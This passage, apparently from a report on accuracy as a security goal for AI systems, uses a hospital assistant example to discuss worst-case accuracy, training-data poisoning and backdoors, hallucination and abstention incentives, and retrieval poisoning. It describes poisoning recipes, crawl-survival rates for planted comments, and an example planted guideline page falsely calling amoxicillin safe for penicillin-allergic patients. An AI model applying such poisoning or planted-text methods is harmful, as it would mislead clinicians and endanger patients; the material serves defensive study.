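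ordinary accuracy = P[*f*(*x*) = *y*], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*.

Now let Δ(*x*) be the set of all versions of *x* that an attacker can submit, including *x* itself. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) defines the worst-case accuracy on a single input as 1 if the model is right on every allowed version. If even one version fools it, the score is 0. The average of these scores is

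worst-case accuracy (inputs) = E[ min over *x*′ in Δ(*x*) of **1**{*f*(*x*′) = *y*} ],

where **1**{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

For an attacker who changes the training data, let *S* be the original dataset, Π(*S*) the set of datasets that he can turn it into, and *f*ₛ′ the model that results from training on *S*′. Then

worst-case accuracy (training data) = min over *S*′ in Π(*S*) of P[*f*ₛ′(*x*) = *y*].

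For attacks on inputs, we take the minimum accuracy for each patient and then average over patients, because a visitor can tailor each letter to a patient. For attacks on training data, we average over patients first and then take the minimum over possible attacks, because the poisoner has to act once, before he knows which patients will come. If he is after one particular patient, the hospital should look at the minimum for that patient instead of an average.

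Neither kind of worst-case accuracy can exceed ordinary accuracy, since the attacker can always choose to change nothing. A good result for one kind is also weak evidence of a good result for the other. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, training a model on altered inputs may make it resist small changes without revealing a hidden trigger in its training data.

Both formulas assume that the attacker's changes don't alter the correct answer *y*. Whether that assumption is right depends on the system's purpose. A letter with false information about the patient's allergies doesn't change the correct answer if the assistant has to state the real allergies, but it does if the assistant only has to summarise the letter. In that case, repeating the false information is not a mistake. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) argues that the usual definitions are inexact and are to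 blame for some claims that a model must give up ordinary accuracy to resist attack.

To see how far average and worst-case accuracy can diverge, suppose the hospital installs a filter for letters with hidden instructions, and the filter misses 1% of them. If an attacker sends 100 such letters and the filter's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

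If the hospital accepts only five letters from the attacker, his chance of success falls to about 5%, so a limit on attempts is useful. But this calculation assumes that he learns nothing from his failures. If he has a copy of the filter, he can test thousands of wordings on it and submit one that works. Papernot explains that an attacker can often build a good enough copy by sending a model chosen inputs and recording its outputs, because different models tend to make many of the same errors. Qi and colleagues make the general point that a failure that happens by accident one time in a million may happen every time for an attacker who can create the conditions that cause it.

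Random testing is a poor way to find such failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) considers a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but searching the way an attacker does may find one. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) adds that even a thorough search around a fixed set of test inputs is only a proxy for the worst case, because worse inputs may exist elsewhere.

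### Enforcement and degrees

Accuracy can be a security goal even though no mechanism can enforce it the way access control enforces permissions. Clark and Wilson left external consistency to people because of this limit. Availability has a similar limit, since no mechanism can guarantee it against a large enough flood of traffic, but it is still one of the three traditional security goals.

Engineers can make errors harder to cause. Papernot adapts the principle of *fail-safe defaults* from Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote a classic set of rules for designing secure computers. A model can withhold low-confidence predictions. If it keeps learning in use, its developer can test each update on separate data and discard the update if performance changes too much. Papernot accepts that an attacker can adapt to the confidence threshold or poison the model more gradually, but both take more effort.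 A supplier can therefore promise a hospital that clerks without permission will not edit the allergy record, but it can promise only that letters containing false information will rarely cause an error, or that causing one this way will be difficult.

Accuracy is also a matter of degree, while a file either matches its hash or doesn't. The hospital can deal with this by setting a threshold, such as 98% worst-case accuracy against a visitor who can submit one letter. Security in general is a matter of degree too. Papernot cites the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who pointed out that no real-world system is perfectly secure and that defenders have to balance the cost of protection against the cost of recovery.

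Deciding which degree to measure is harder. Suppose two assistants have the same 100 patients, and an attacker has 1,000 possible wordings of a false letter for each patient. Assistant A withstands all the wordings for 30 patients and none for the other 70. Assistant B withstands 999 of the 1,000 wordings for every patient. The table shows the expected share of patients whose summaries stay correct.

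| What the attacker does for each patient | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Tries one wording at random | 30% | 99.9% |
| Tries ten different wordings at random | 30% | 99% |
| Tries all 1,000 wordings | 30% | 0% |

Assistant B has a worst-case accuracy of zero, the same as an assistant with no defence. *How many perturbations break this model?* criticises worst-case accuracy for favouring defences that work completely for some inputs over defences that work partly for all of them. If visitors get one letter each and can't practise beforehand, Assistant B is much better. If anyone can download the model and search for wording that works, Assistant A is better, although 70 of its 100 patients are still unprotected.

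## Accuracy of data

The false letters in these examples reach the assistant while it is working. Inaccuracies can also enter its data much earlier, in the records staff type into the hospital's database and in the text and labels the model learned from. A nurse can correct a record in seconds, but a false page in the training data is harder to correct because deleting it doesn't reverse its effect on the model's parameters.

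### Valid values and right values

The international standard ISO/IEC 25012, *Software engineering* (2008), sets out a quality model for structured data, such as the fields of a patient record. It defines data quality as the degree to which data satisfy stated and implied needs under specified conditions, and divides it into fifteen characteristics. One of these, accuracy, has two parts. *Syntactic accuracy* is how close a stored value is to the values that are valid for its field. *Semantic accuracy* is how close the stored value is to the right value.

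If a nurse records a penicillin allergy as "penicilin", the entry is syntactically inaccurate. Most doctors would still understand it, but a program that searches for the exact word "penicillin" would miss it. If the nurse types "ibuprofen" instead, the entry is a valid drug name but the wrong one. A computer can catch the misspelling by comparing the entry with a list of drugs, but somebody has to check with the patient to find out that the drug is wrong.

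Completeness, consistency and currentness are separate characteristics in the standard. The table shows how each could fail for a patient whose record should list a penicillin allergy, except in the last row, where the patient no longer has the allergy.

| What the hospital has stored | What fails |
|---|---|
| "Penicilin" | Syntactic accuracy |
| "Ibuprofen" | Semantic accuracy |
| Nothing | Completeness |
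| "Penicillin" on the ward, "none" in the pharmacy | Consistency |
| "Penicillin", years after a test ruled it out | Currentness |

These failures overlap. The ward and pharmacy records can't both be right, so their inconsistency is evidence of an inaccurate value. But two records can agree because somebody copied a mistake from one into the other. The outdated entry is now semantically wrong, and calling it a failure of currentness explains how it became wrong.

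Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, asked data users what they want from data. They collected 179 attributes of data quality from 25 people in industry and 112 business students with work experience. They then mailed a list of 118 attributes to 1,500 business school graduates, and 355 returned usable ratings on a scale from 1 (extremely important) to 9 (not important). "Accuracy" and "correct" were rated most important, with averages of 1.77 and 1.82. But 99 of the 118 attributes averaged 5 or better, so Wang and Strong concluded that quality must also cover whether data suit the task and whether people can interpret and access them. One of their examples is a New York bank whose credit-risk database was only 60% complete, so its users had to double-check it.

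A rating of 5 is only the midpoint of the scale, so "99 important attributes" overstates the result. The questionnaire also didn't define the attributes, and some respondents may have counted a missing value as inaccurate. The survey is still good evidence that accuracy matters most to users but isn't enough for them.

### Disputed labels and sincere falsehoods

These definitions assume there is a right value. Suppose the hospital wants to train a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, and three radiologists label each image. On one image, two see pneumonia and the third doesn't.

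If a later laboratory test can settle the matter, its result is the reference value and at least one radiologist was wrong. Without such a test, the hospital might take the majority opinion. If each radiologist is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). The gain is smaller if the same faint shadows mislead all three, which seems likely.

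The hospital could also store the split, as "two out of three", so that the model learns which images are hard to read. That label accurately records what the radiologists thought. It doesn't mean that the patient has a 67% chance of pneumonia, and a developer who reads it that way is relying on an interpretation that nobody checked. For some labels, such as whether a summary is "helpful", no test could determine the right answer. Such a label is accurate if it follows the written instructions or matches the view of a stated group of people.

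Web text raises a similar difficulty. *What is Data Quality?* (Lukyanenko, 2025) defines accuracy as how faithfully data represent the underlying fact they capture. If someone believes the Earth is flat, an accurate dataset will record that belief. Similarly, a forum post that falsely claims garlic cures pneumonia may still accurately record its writer's opinion.

Lukyanenko objects to defining accuracy by what users need, because users can be mistaken about whether data are accurate. The objection is fair, but the purpose still matters because it determines which fact the data should capture. The garlic post is accurate data for a study of popular beliefs about medicine but inaccurate data for a model that will advise patients. Developers of language models collect text for both purposes at once. They want the model to know what people say about garlic without recommending it, but the post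 usually has no label to distinguish these uses.

### Random errors and chosen errors

Wrong training data harm a model to very different degrees, depending on where the errors fall. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 old prescriptions that pharmacists have marked "safe" or "unsafe". For some type of prescription, let *p* be the share that is really unsafe, and suppose that each label is wrong with probability η, regardless of the prescription. The share marked "unsafe" is then

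(1 − η)*p* + η(1 − *p*) = η + (1 − 2η)*p*.

As long as η is below one half, this is more than one half exactly when *p* is. So a model that follows the majority label will give the same answers as it would with perfect labels, if it has enough examples and doesn't memorise individual mistakes. Wrong labels distort its confidence more than its answers. If a combination of drugs is always unsafe and 20% of the labels are wrong, the model will learn that the combination is unsafe 80% of the time. The model is then poorly *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence doesn't match the share of its answers that prove correct.

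Now suppose that only five of the 10,000 prescriptions contain a certain rare combination, and that all five are unsafe. Even if 20% of all labels are wrong at random, the chance that most of these five are wrong is about 6%. An attacker who can choose which labels to change needs to change only three, or 0.03% of the total, and the model will then probably approve the combination every time. If three errors fell at random among the 10,000 labels, the chance that all three would be in this group would be about 1 in 17 billion.

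Accidental errors can also be systematic. If an old version of the pharmacy software marked every rare combination "safe" by default, those labels would be as misleading as the attacker's.

Language models learn from running text more than from labels, and random errors affect them gradually. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies what happens as the corrupted share of the training text rises. It measures the damage by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that the model is choosing between at each step. If ε is the corrupted share, the damage is

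Δ(ε) = perplexity of the corrupted model ÷ perplexity of a matching clean model − 1,

with both perplexities measured on clean text. The damage from a given share depends on the size of the model and on how far its training has progressed, so no fixed percentage of bad text is safe for every model.

### Poisoning with a few hundred documents

Researchers used to measure data poisoning by the percentage of training data that the attacker controls. This made large models look safer, since 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch.

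Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to create a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in the input. Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data and compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger. They counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a success.

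The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the rise exceeded 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of documents and hardly on their share of the data. The same pattern appeared when the team poisoned the smaller datasets that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant.

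This is strong evidence about a narrow behaviour. No clean document contains the trigger, so none contradicts the lesson that gibberish follows it. But thousands of pages describe penicillin accurately, and a false claim about it may well need more than 250 documents to outweigh them. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that a commercial model goes through, and they found that more training on clean text can weaken a backdoor.

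### False medical text

A January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* bears more directly on accuracy, because its planted text made false claims and used no trigger. Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public collection of training text, by adding AI-generated medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where Oermann is a neurosurgeon, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. Tian and Rizoiu note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) that clinicians judged the harm in the generated passages under blinded conditions. The study also used unpoisoned models for comparison.

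The standard public benchmarks for medical models did not detect the poisoned ones. A small calculation suggests why. If a test has 1,000 questions, only five concern the poisoned topic, and the model now gets all five wrong, its score falls by at most half a percentage point. Developers would put a change of that size down to chance. (The test's own answers may contain errors too.)

Tian and Rizoiu studied what happens after a model learns a falsehood. They further trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country, and trained matching models on the true capitals. When asked directly, the misled models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of cases. The same models then played a game that required them to use the fact. Each model answered seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule turned its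 answers into a choice among eight cards.

The false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthfully trained models. But total accuracy in the game fell by as much as 26.4 points, from 88.1% to 61.7% for Gemma-2-9B, the worst affected model. The planted answer accounted for only 10.3 points of that drop. The rest came from choices of other wrong cities, which a search for "Berlin" would miss.

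General benchmarks were again a poor guide to whether a model had learned falsehoods. One of the models lost 4.39 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with 14,042 questions, after learning false capitals. Its truthful counterpart lost 0.31 points less, a difference that could easily be chance, so most of the drop came from the further training itself rather than the falsehoods.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that more than 180 people had been arrested for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven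 of the 15 answers gave the figure 183. The researchers also tested passages that would have passed a check of the numbers alone, because they gave the correct count of 24 but kept the words "arrests for arson". In that test, 58.3% of the answers still asserted the arrests.

The bushfire study covers one family of claims, with three training runs per condition, so the percentages are rough. The difference in results between the misleading and neutral posts is too large to be due to one unusual run, though in the run with the weakest effect only two of 12 answers repeated the claim.

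### How much poison gets through

An attacker outside the company can't simply add documents to a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted web comment would get there, without posting any on real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. About 71.9% of simulated comments survived the software that extracts text from a page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for form, language and quality. The chance that an attempt succeeds is therefore

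0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages, which is a lot for a person but feasible for automated software. The estimate depends on one developer's published filters and may be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that don't show on the page.

Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over its rival. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model's preference for the favoured brand rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After a round of clean training on instructions and answers, 2.6 percentage points of that increase remained. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, compared with less than 15% in the two largest.

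This advantage of larger models doesn't hold for every kind of poisoning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors that survived several rounds of clean training, especially in larger models. The difference may come from the trigger. Ordinary training examples could easily weaken a general preference for one brand, but they never contain the backdoor's trigger, so they do little to weaken the behavior that follows it. This explanation is a guess, because the two teams also used different training recipes. Even the largest models in these experiments are small by commercial standards.

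### Model output as training data

A model's own mistakes can also become training data. The hospital might train the next version of the assistant on summaries the current one wrote, and the web pages that developers collect for training now contain a good deal of text written by language models.

When a model is trained on summaries written by its previous version, rare cases disappear first. Suppose 1% of patients react to a certain dye, and a hospital trains each new version only on 100 summaries from the previous one. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the reaction is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, neither the next version nor any later one learns that the reaction exists. The summaries could therefore become less and less representative of the patients even if each one is correct.

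This effect is called *model collapse*, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known. In their experiments, each generation of models learned mainly from the previous generation's output, and the results got worse with each generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers normally keep their old data. When they added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing that data, the models did not collapse. They also proved that, for a simple statistical model, the error stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

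The reply is convincing about collapse, but keeping the original data doesn't make the added data true. If the assistant misreads blank allergy fields as "no known allergies", thousands of incorrect summaries will be in the training set with the correct ones. The hospital also has to know which records are original, and it may not be able to tell if its database stores nurses' notes and the assistant's summaries in the same field.

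### Protecting data before training

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in other countries published guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and *drift*, a change in the world or in the inputs that makes a system less accurate. Its recommendations include hashes, digital signatures and provenance records, which show where data came from and what was done to it.

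Hashes are useful when a dataset is a list of web addresses, because an attacker can buy an expired domain and change the content at its addresses. If the developer hashed the original content when making the list, comparing hashes would reveal the change, but it wouldn't show whether either version is true.

Developers can also use provenance records to check data. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains an open standard for these records. A C2PA record accompanies an image or other file and lists how it was made and edited. A digital signature and a hash tie the list to the content. The record can help a developer separate camera images from generated ones, which is important for avoiding model collapse. But anyone can strip the record from a file, so a missing record is little evidence of how the file was made.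 A photograph with a valid record may also show a staged scene.

Choosing training sources is cruder and probably more effective. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text that outsiders have added. Each measure also loses some true text. For example, a patient forum may be the only place that mentions a rare side effect.

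Automatic error detection examines the items themselves. An *outlier detector* looks for items that are unlike the rest. It should find gibberish easily, but a fluent false claim about penicillin looks much like a true one. To improve the quality of web text, some developers have a model rewrite it before training. Graf and colleagues similarly found that this rewriting removed the more artificial kinds of poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

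A *label-error detector* trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict the labels in the rest, and flags labels that contradict its confident predictions. This works well for random mistakes, because most similar examples are labelled correctly. It can fail badly on the rare combination of drugs. With three of the five labels changed to "safe", the false labels are the majority, and the detector may flag the two correct ones. A pharmacist who checks every flag against the medical literature would notice this, but software that deletes flagged items would remove the correct labels and leave the attacker's false ones.

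### Training on partitions

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part based only on the item itself, so adding or deleting one item affects only one part and can change at most one vote.

Suppose there are 25 models and the assistant has to say whether a drug is safe for a patient. Seventeen vote "unsafe" and eight vote "safe". Each poisoned document can at best turn one "unsafe" vote into a "safe" one:

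- With four poisoned documents, the result is at worst 13 to 12, and "unsafe" still wins.
- With five, it could be 12 to 13, and the answer changes.

The answer is therefore certified against any four added or deleted documents, whatever they contain. In general, if the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the answer is safe against *r* such changes when *a* − *b* > 2*r*. Replacing a document counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

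Certifying an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the number that Souly and colleagues needed, requires a winning margin of more than 500 votes, so it takes at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Each model would learn from about 0.2% of the data and would be much weaker than a single model trained on all of it. The method suits small classifiers better than large language models.

The certificate guarantees only that a limited number of changes to the data could not have altered the answer, not that the answer is correct. If most of the original pages are wrong about the drug, all 25 models may give the same wrong answer, which would then have the strongest possible certificate.

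### Checking and correcting a trained model

If false data have already reached the model, the developer can compare its output with a trusted source. Oermann's team built a check that uses a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores medical facts as relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone reports that the check caught 91.9% of the malicious content from poisoned models in a simulation.

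False alarms matter as well. Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 passages a week, ten of them harmful, and the check catches nine of those but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Staff would get about 500 false warnings and nine correct ones, and might soon stop reading the warnings. The graph itself also has to be accurate and up to date, though a few thousand facts about drugs are much easier to review than billions of web pages.

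Retraining a model on true data can fail to repair the damage done by false data. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on data in which false capitals replaced the true ones, then retrained it on the true ones. Afterwards, the model preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but in the card game it was right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking a card at random. A model that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same corrective training. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

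These corrections used a single small model and three runs, so other models may recover better. Until somebody shows that they do, a developer who finds false data is safer retraining from a copy of the model saved before it learned that data, if one exists.

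## Accuracy of the information an AI system gives

An AI system trained on correct data can still make false statements. The medication assistant could be trained on excellent textbooks and still list an allergy the patient doesn't have. It could also copy a false record exactly. The hospital would find that summary accurate if it checked it against the record, but not if it checked it against the facts about the patient.

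### True, faithful and properly cited

A generated statement is *true* if it agrees with the world, and *faithful* if the source the system worked from supports it. It is *properly cited* if the system names a source that exists and supports the statement. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses "hallucination" for fluent output that is factually incorrect, unsupported or unfaithful to its context. The term covers both false and unfaithful statements, so readers can't properly interpret a published hallucination rate without knowing which failures the researchers counted.

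The table shows four summaries for a patient who is allergic to penicillin.

| Record | Summary | True | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Allergic to penicillin" | "Allergic to penicillin" | Yes | Yes |
| "No drug allergies" | "No drug allergies" | No | Yes |
| Blank | "Allergic to penicillin" | Yes | No |
| Blank | "No drug allergies" | No | No |

Comparing the summary with the record will not reveal the error if the record wrongly states "no drug allergies". If the record is blank, the assistant may guess a penicillin allergy because it is a common drug allergy. The guess is right for this patient but would be wrong for most patients with a blank record, and a test that counts only true statements would mark it correct.

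An AI system can give correct information but cite the wrong source for it. Suppose the ward record lists the allergy, and the assistant reports it but attributes it to a family doctor's letter that doesn't mention allergies. A doctor who opens the letter to check how bad the reaction was will find nothing about it. A correct citation of a false record is more useful, because the doctor can use it to find out who made the entry and when.

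AI systems can also misreport audio. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on how to study AI hallucinations, cites research in which OpenAI's speech recognition system, Whisper, added invented content to transcripts of medical conversations. A doctor who wasn't in the room could not tell the invented sentences from the real ones.

### Errors from pretraining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why models make false statements. It begins by showing that *pretraining*, the initial training on raw text, leads to errors even if all the text is true.

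Their proof compares writing statements with recognising valid ones. Let *V* be the set of plausible statements that are valid and *E* the set of plausible statements that are errors. Now take a mixture in which half the statements come from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and try to sort them. Any language model can do this, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to call a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. Then

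err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

In this bound, err is the share of errors in what the model writes, and err_IIV is the share of statements it sorts wrongly (IIV stands for "Is-It-Valid"). The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong. The last term, δ, is a calibration gap, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's fit to the text. If both terms are close to zero, a model that sorts 10% of statements wrongly will make errors in at least about 20% of what it writes.

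Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Einstein's birthday appears on thousands of pages, but many people's birthdays appear only in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues use an estimator from the mathematician Alan Turing: the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample indicates how much of the next sample will be new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data occur exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. In full, the bound is

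err ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact occurs once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of examples. It holds with probability of at least 99%. With *s* = 20%, *m* = 364 and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. With one million examples the bound falls to about 8%, so it is informative only for large datasets.

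The bound doesn't explain every hallucination. Most publications appear in several places, such as journal pages and their authors' websites, yet models are notorious for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version (*Nature*, April 2026), suggests that the models themselves cause these errors, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

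The theory's connection to truth is also limited. According to *Innovation* (2026), Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the distribution of documents from which the training data is drawn. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. Kalai and colleagues let *E* be any set of errors, but they still assume that the training text contains none. They expect real text, which contains mistakes, to produce higher error rates.

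None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program could answer only the questions that its database or calculator covers, reply "I don't know" to the rest, and never be wrong. The first inequality implies that such a program has a large δ, so it does not imitate its training text well. Developers can accept this poorer imitation after pretraining, when they train the model to be useful.

### Why guessing pays

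Kalai and colleagues argue that false statements survive the later rounds of training because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, might still score an "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up details.

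The *Nature* version reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that has probability *p* of being right then expects

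*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Abstaining scores zero and is better. At 80% confidence the expected score is +0.2, and the model should answer. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

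Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question matters because a model can't otherwise tell an exam from a consultation. GPT-5-mini can apparently adjust, since its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7% when it was prompted to always guess. But patients and doctors rarely state a threshold, and the right one varies because a wrong ward telephone number wastes a minute, while wrongly reporting that a patient has no drug allergies could kill them.

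### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this explanation. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, must always produce a next word. Its probabilities reflect which words occur together in text, so a low probability indicates that a wording has little precedent, not that the model has detected a gap in its knowledge. They conclude that only an external check, not better grading, can remove hallucination. Their "Licensing Oracle" compares each claim with a structured set of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails the check. They report that it prevented all false answers in their experiments.

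"I don't know" is itself a learned piece of text, but models can evidently learn when to produce it. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models classified microbes with invented names and could answer "NA". The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% to 92% across the models. These models presumably have broadly similar architectures, so architecture alone can't explain the difference. The oracle's perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because a checker that holds all the relevant facts could answer the questions itself.

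Kalai and colleagues argue that a model gives false answers because it lacks the fact and because training rewards it for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a more serious objection, pointing out that their analysis doesn't separate these two causes by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both, but an honest reply looks different in each case.

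Other experiments give the incentive account some support. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models with rewards for abstaining. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a test by Kirichenko and colleagues on 20 datasets, where training models to reason at length worsened their abstention by 24% on average. Such training typically rewards a correct final answer, so a decline is expected under the incentive account. However, the average comes from only two pairs of models.

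### Measured error rates

The *Nature* version also reports results for four leading models of the time, which the researchers ran on SimpleQA in February 2026. They tested each model alone and with a simple check in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. The score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. The shares of wrong answers can be calculated from the other figures, apart from rounding errors.

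| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | 61% | 9% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 0.05 | 42% | 14% | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 0.02 | 36% | 15% | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 0.07 | 34% | 20% | 0.14 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises its penalised score. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the prompt stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, which is worse than a program would have scored by replying "I don't know" to every question.

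The researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best. SimpleQA also asks about obscure matters, such as the years in which a Mexican general was vice president, so error rates on everyday questions are probably much lower. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the invented microbes but got about 44% of the SimpleQA questions wrong. The microbe prompt explicitly allowed "NA", which must have helped. Models may also detect an unfamiliar name more easily than a wrong date for a familiar person.

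SimpleQA tests whether answers are true, while FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind published in December 2024, tests whether they are faithful to a source document. It has 1,719 tasks, each with a document and a request that the model must answer from that document alone. Three language models judge whether the answer addresses the request and whether the document supports everything in the answer. The best model at launch scored about 84%. A model could repeat every mistake in the documents and still get a perfect score.

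*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, provides the best evidence on assistants that the public uses. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news.

According to the BBC/EBU report, 45% of the AI assistants' answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing issues were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and include attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, while every other assistant was below 25%. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives 20% as the share of answers with major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated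 information. The 20% figure is the better measure of false statements, though readers often quote the 45%.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since the assistants compete with their websites and the EBU is pressing regulators to act. But trained journalists in many newsrooms found similar problems, and the study also recorded progress. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the new one, apparently for the BBC's own questions. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

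Evidence from hospitals is more limited. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a literature review, included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or evaluations of models.

### Poisoned documents in retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation should reduce errors about rare facts, because the system can look them up. It also lets an attacker change an answer without modifying the model, by inserting malicious content into the documents, files or stored memory that the system searches. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this *knowledge poisoning*.

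Retrieval systems commonly convert the question and every stored document into lists of numbers and fetch the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. The attacker's text therefore has to resemble the question closely enough for the system to fetch it, and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. For example, he might add a page to the hospital's guideline library that begins with the question "Is amoxicillin safe for patients with a penicillin allergy?" and continues with a confident "yes". (Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin.)

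Recent attacks are designed to need less material and get past more defences. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents a "single-shot" attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) deals with a store of building regulations, where a false figure could end up in a real design. It cites a 2026 conference poster whose title begins "Reranker helps, but not enough". A *reranker* is a program that sorts the fetched documents by relevance before the model reads them.

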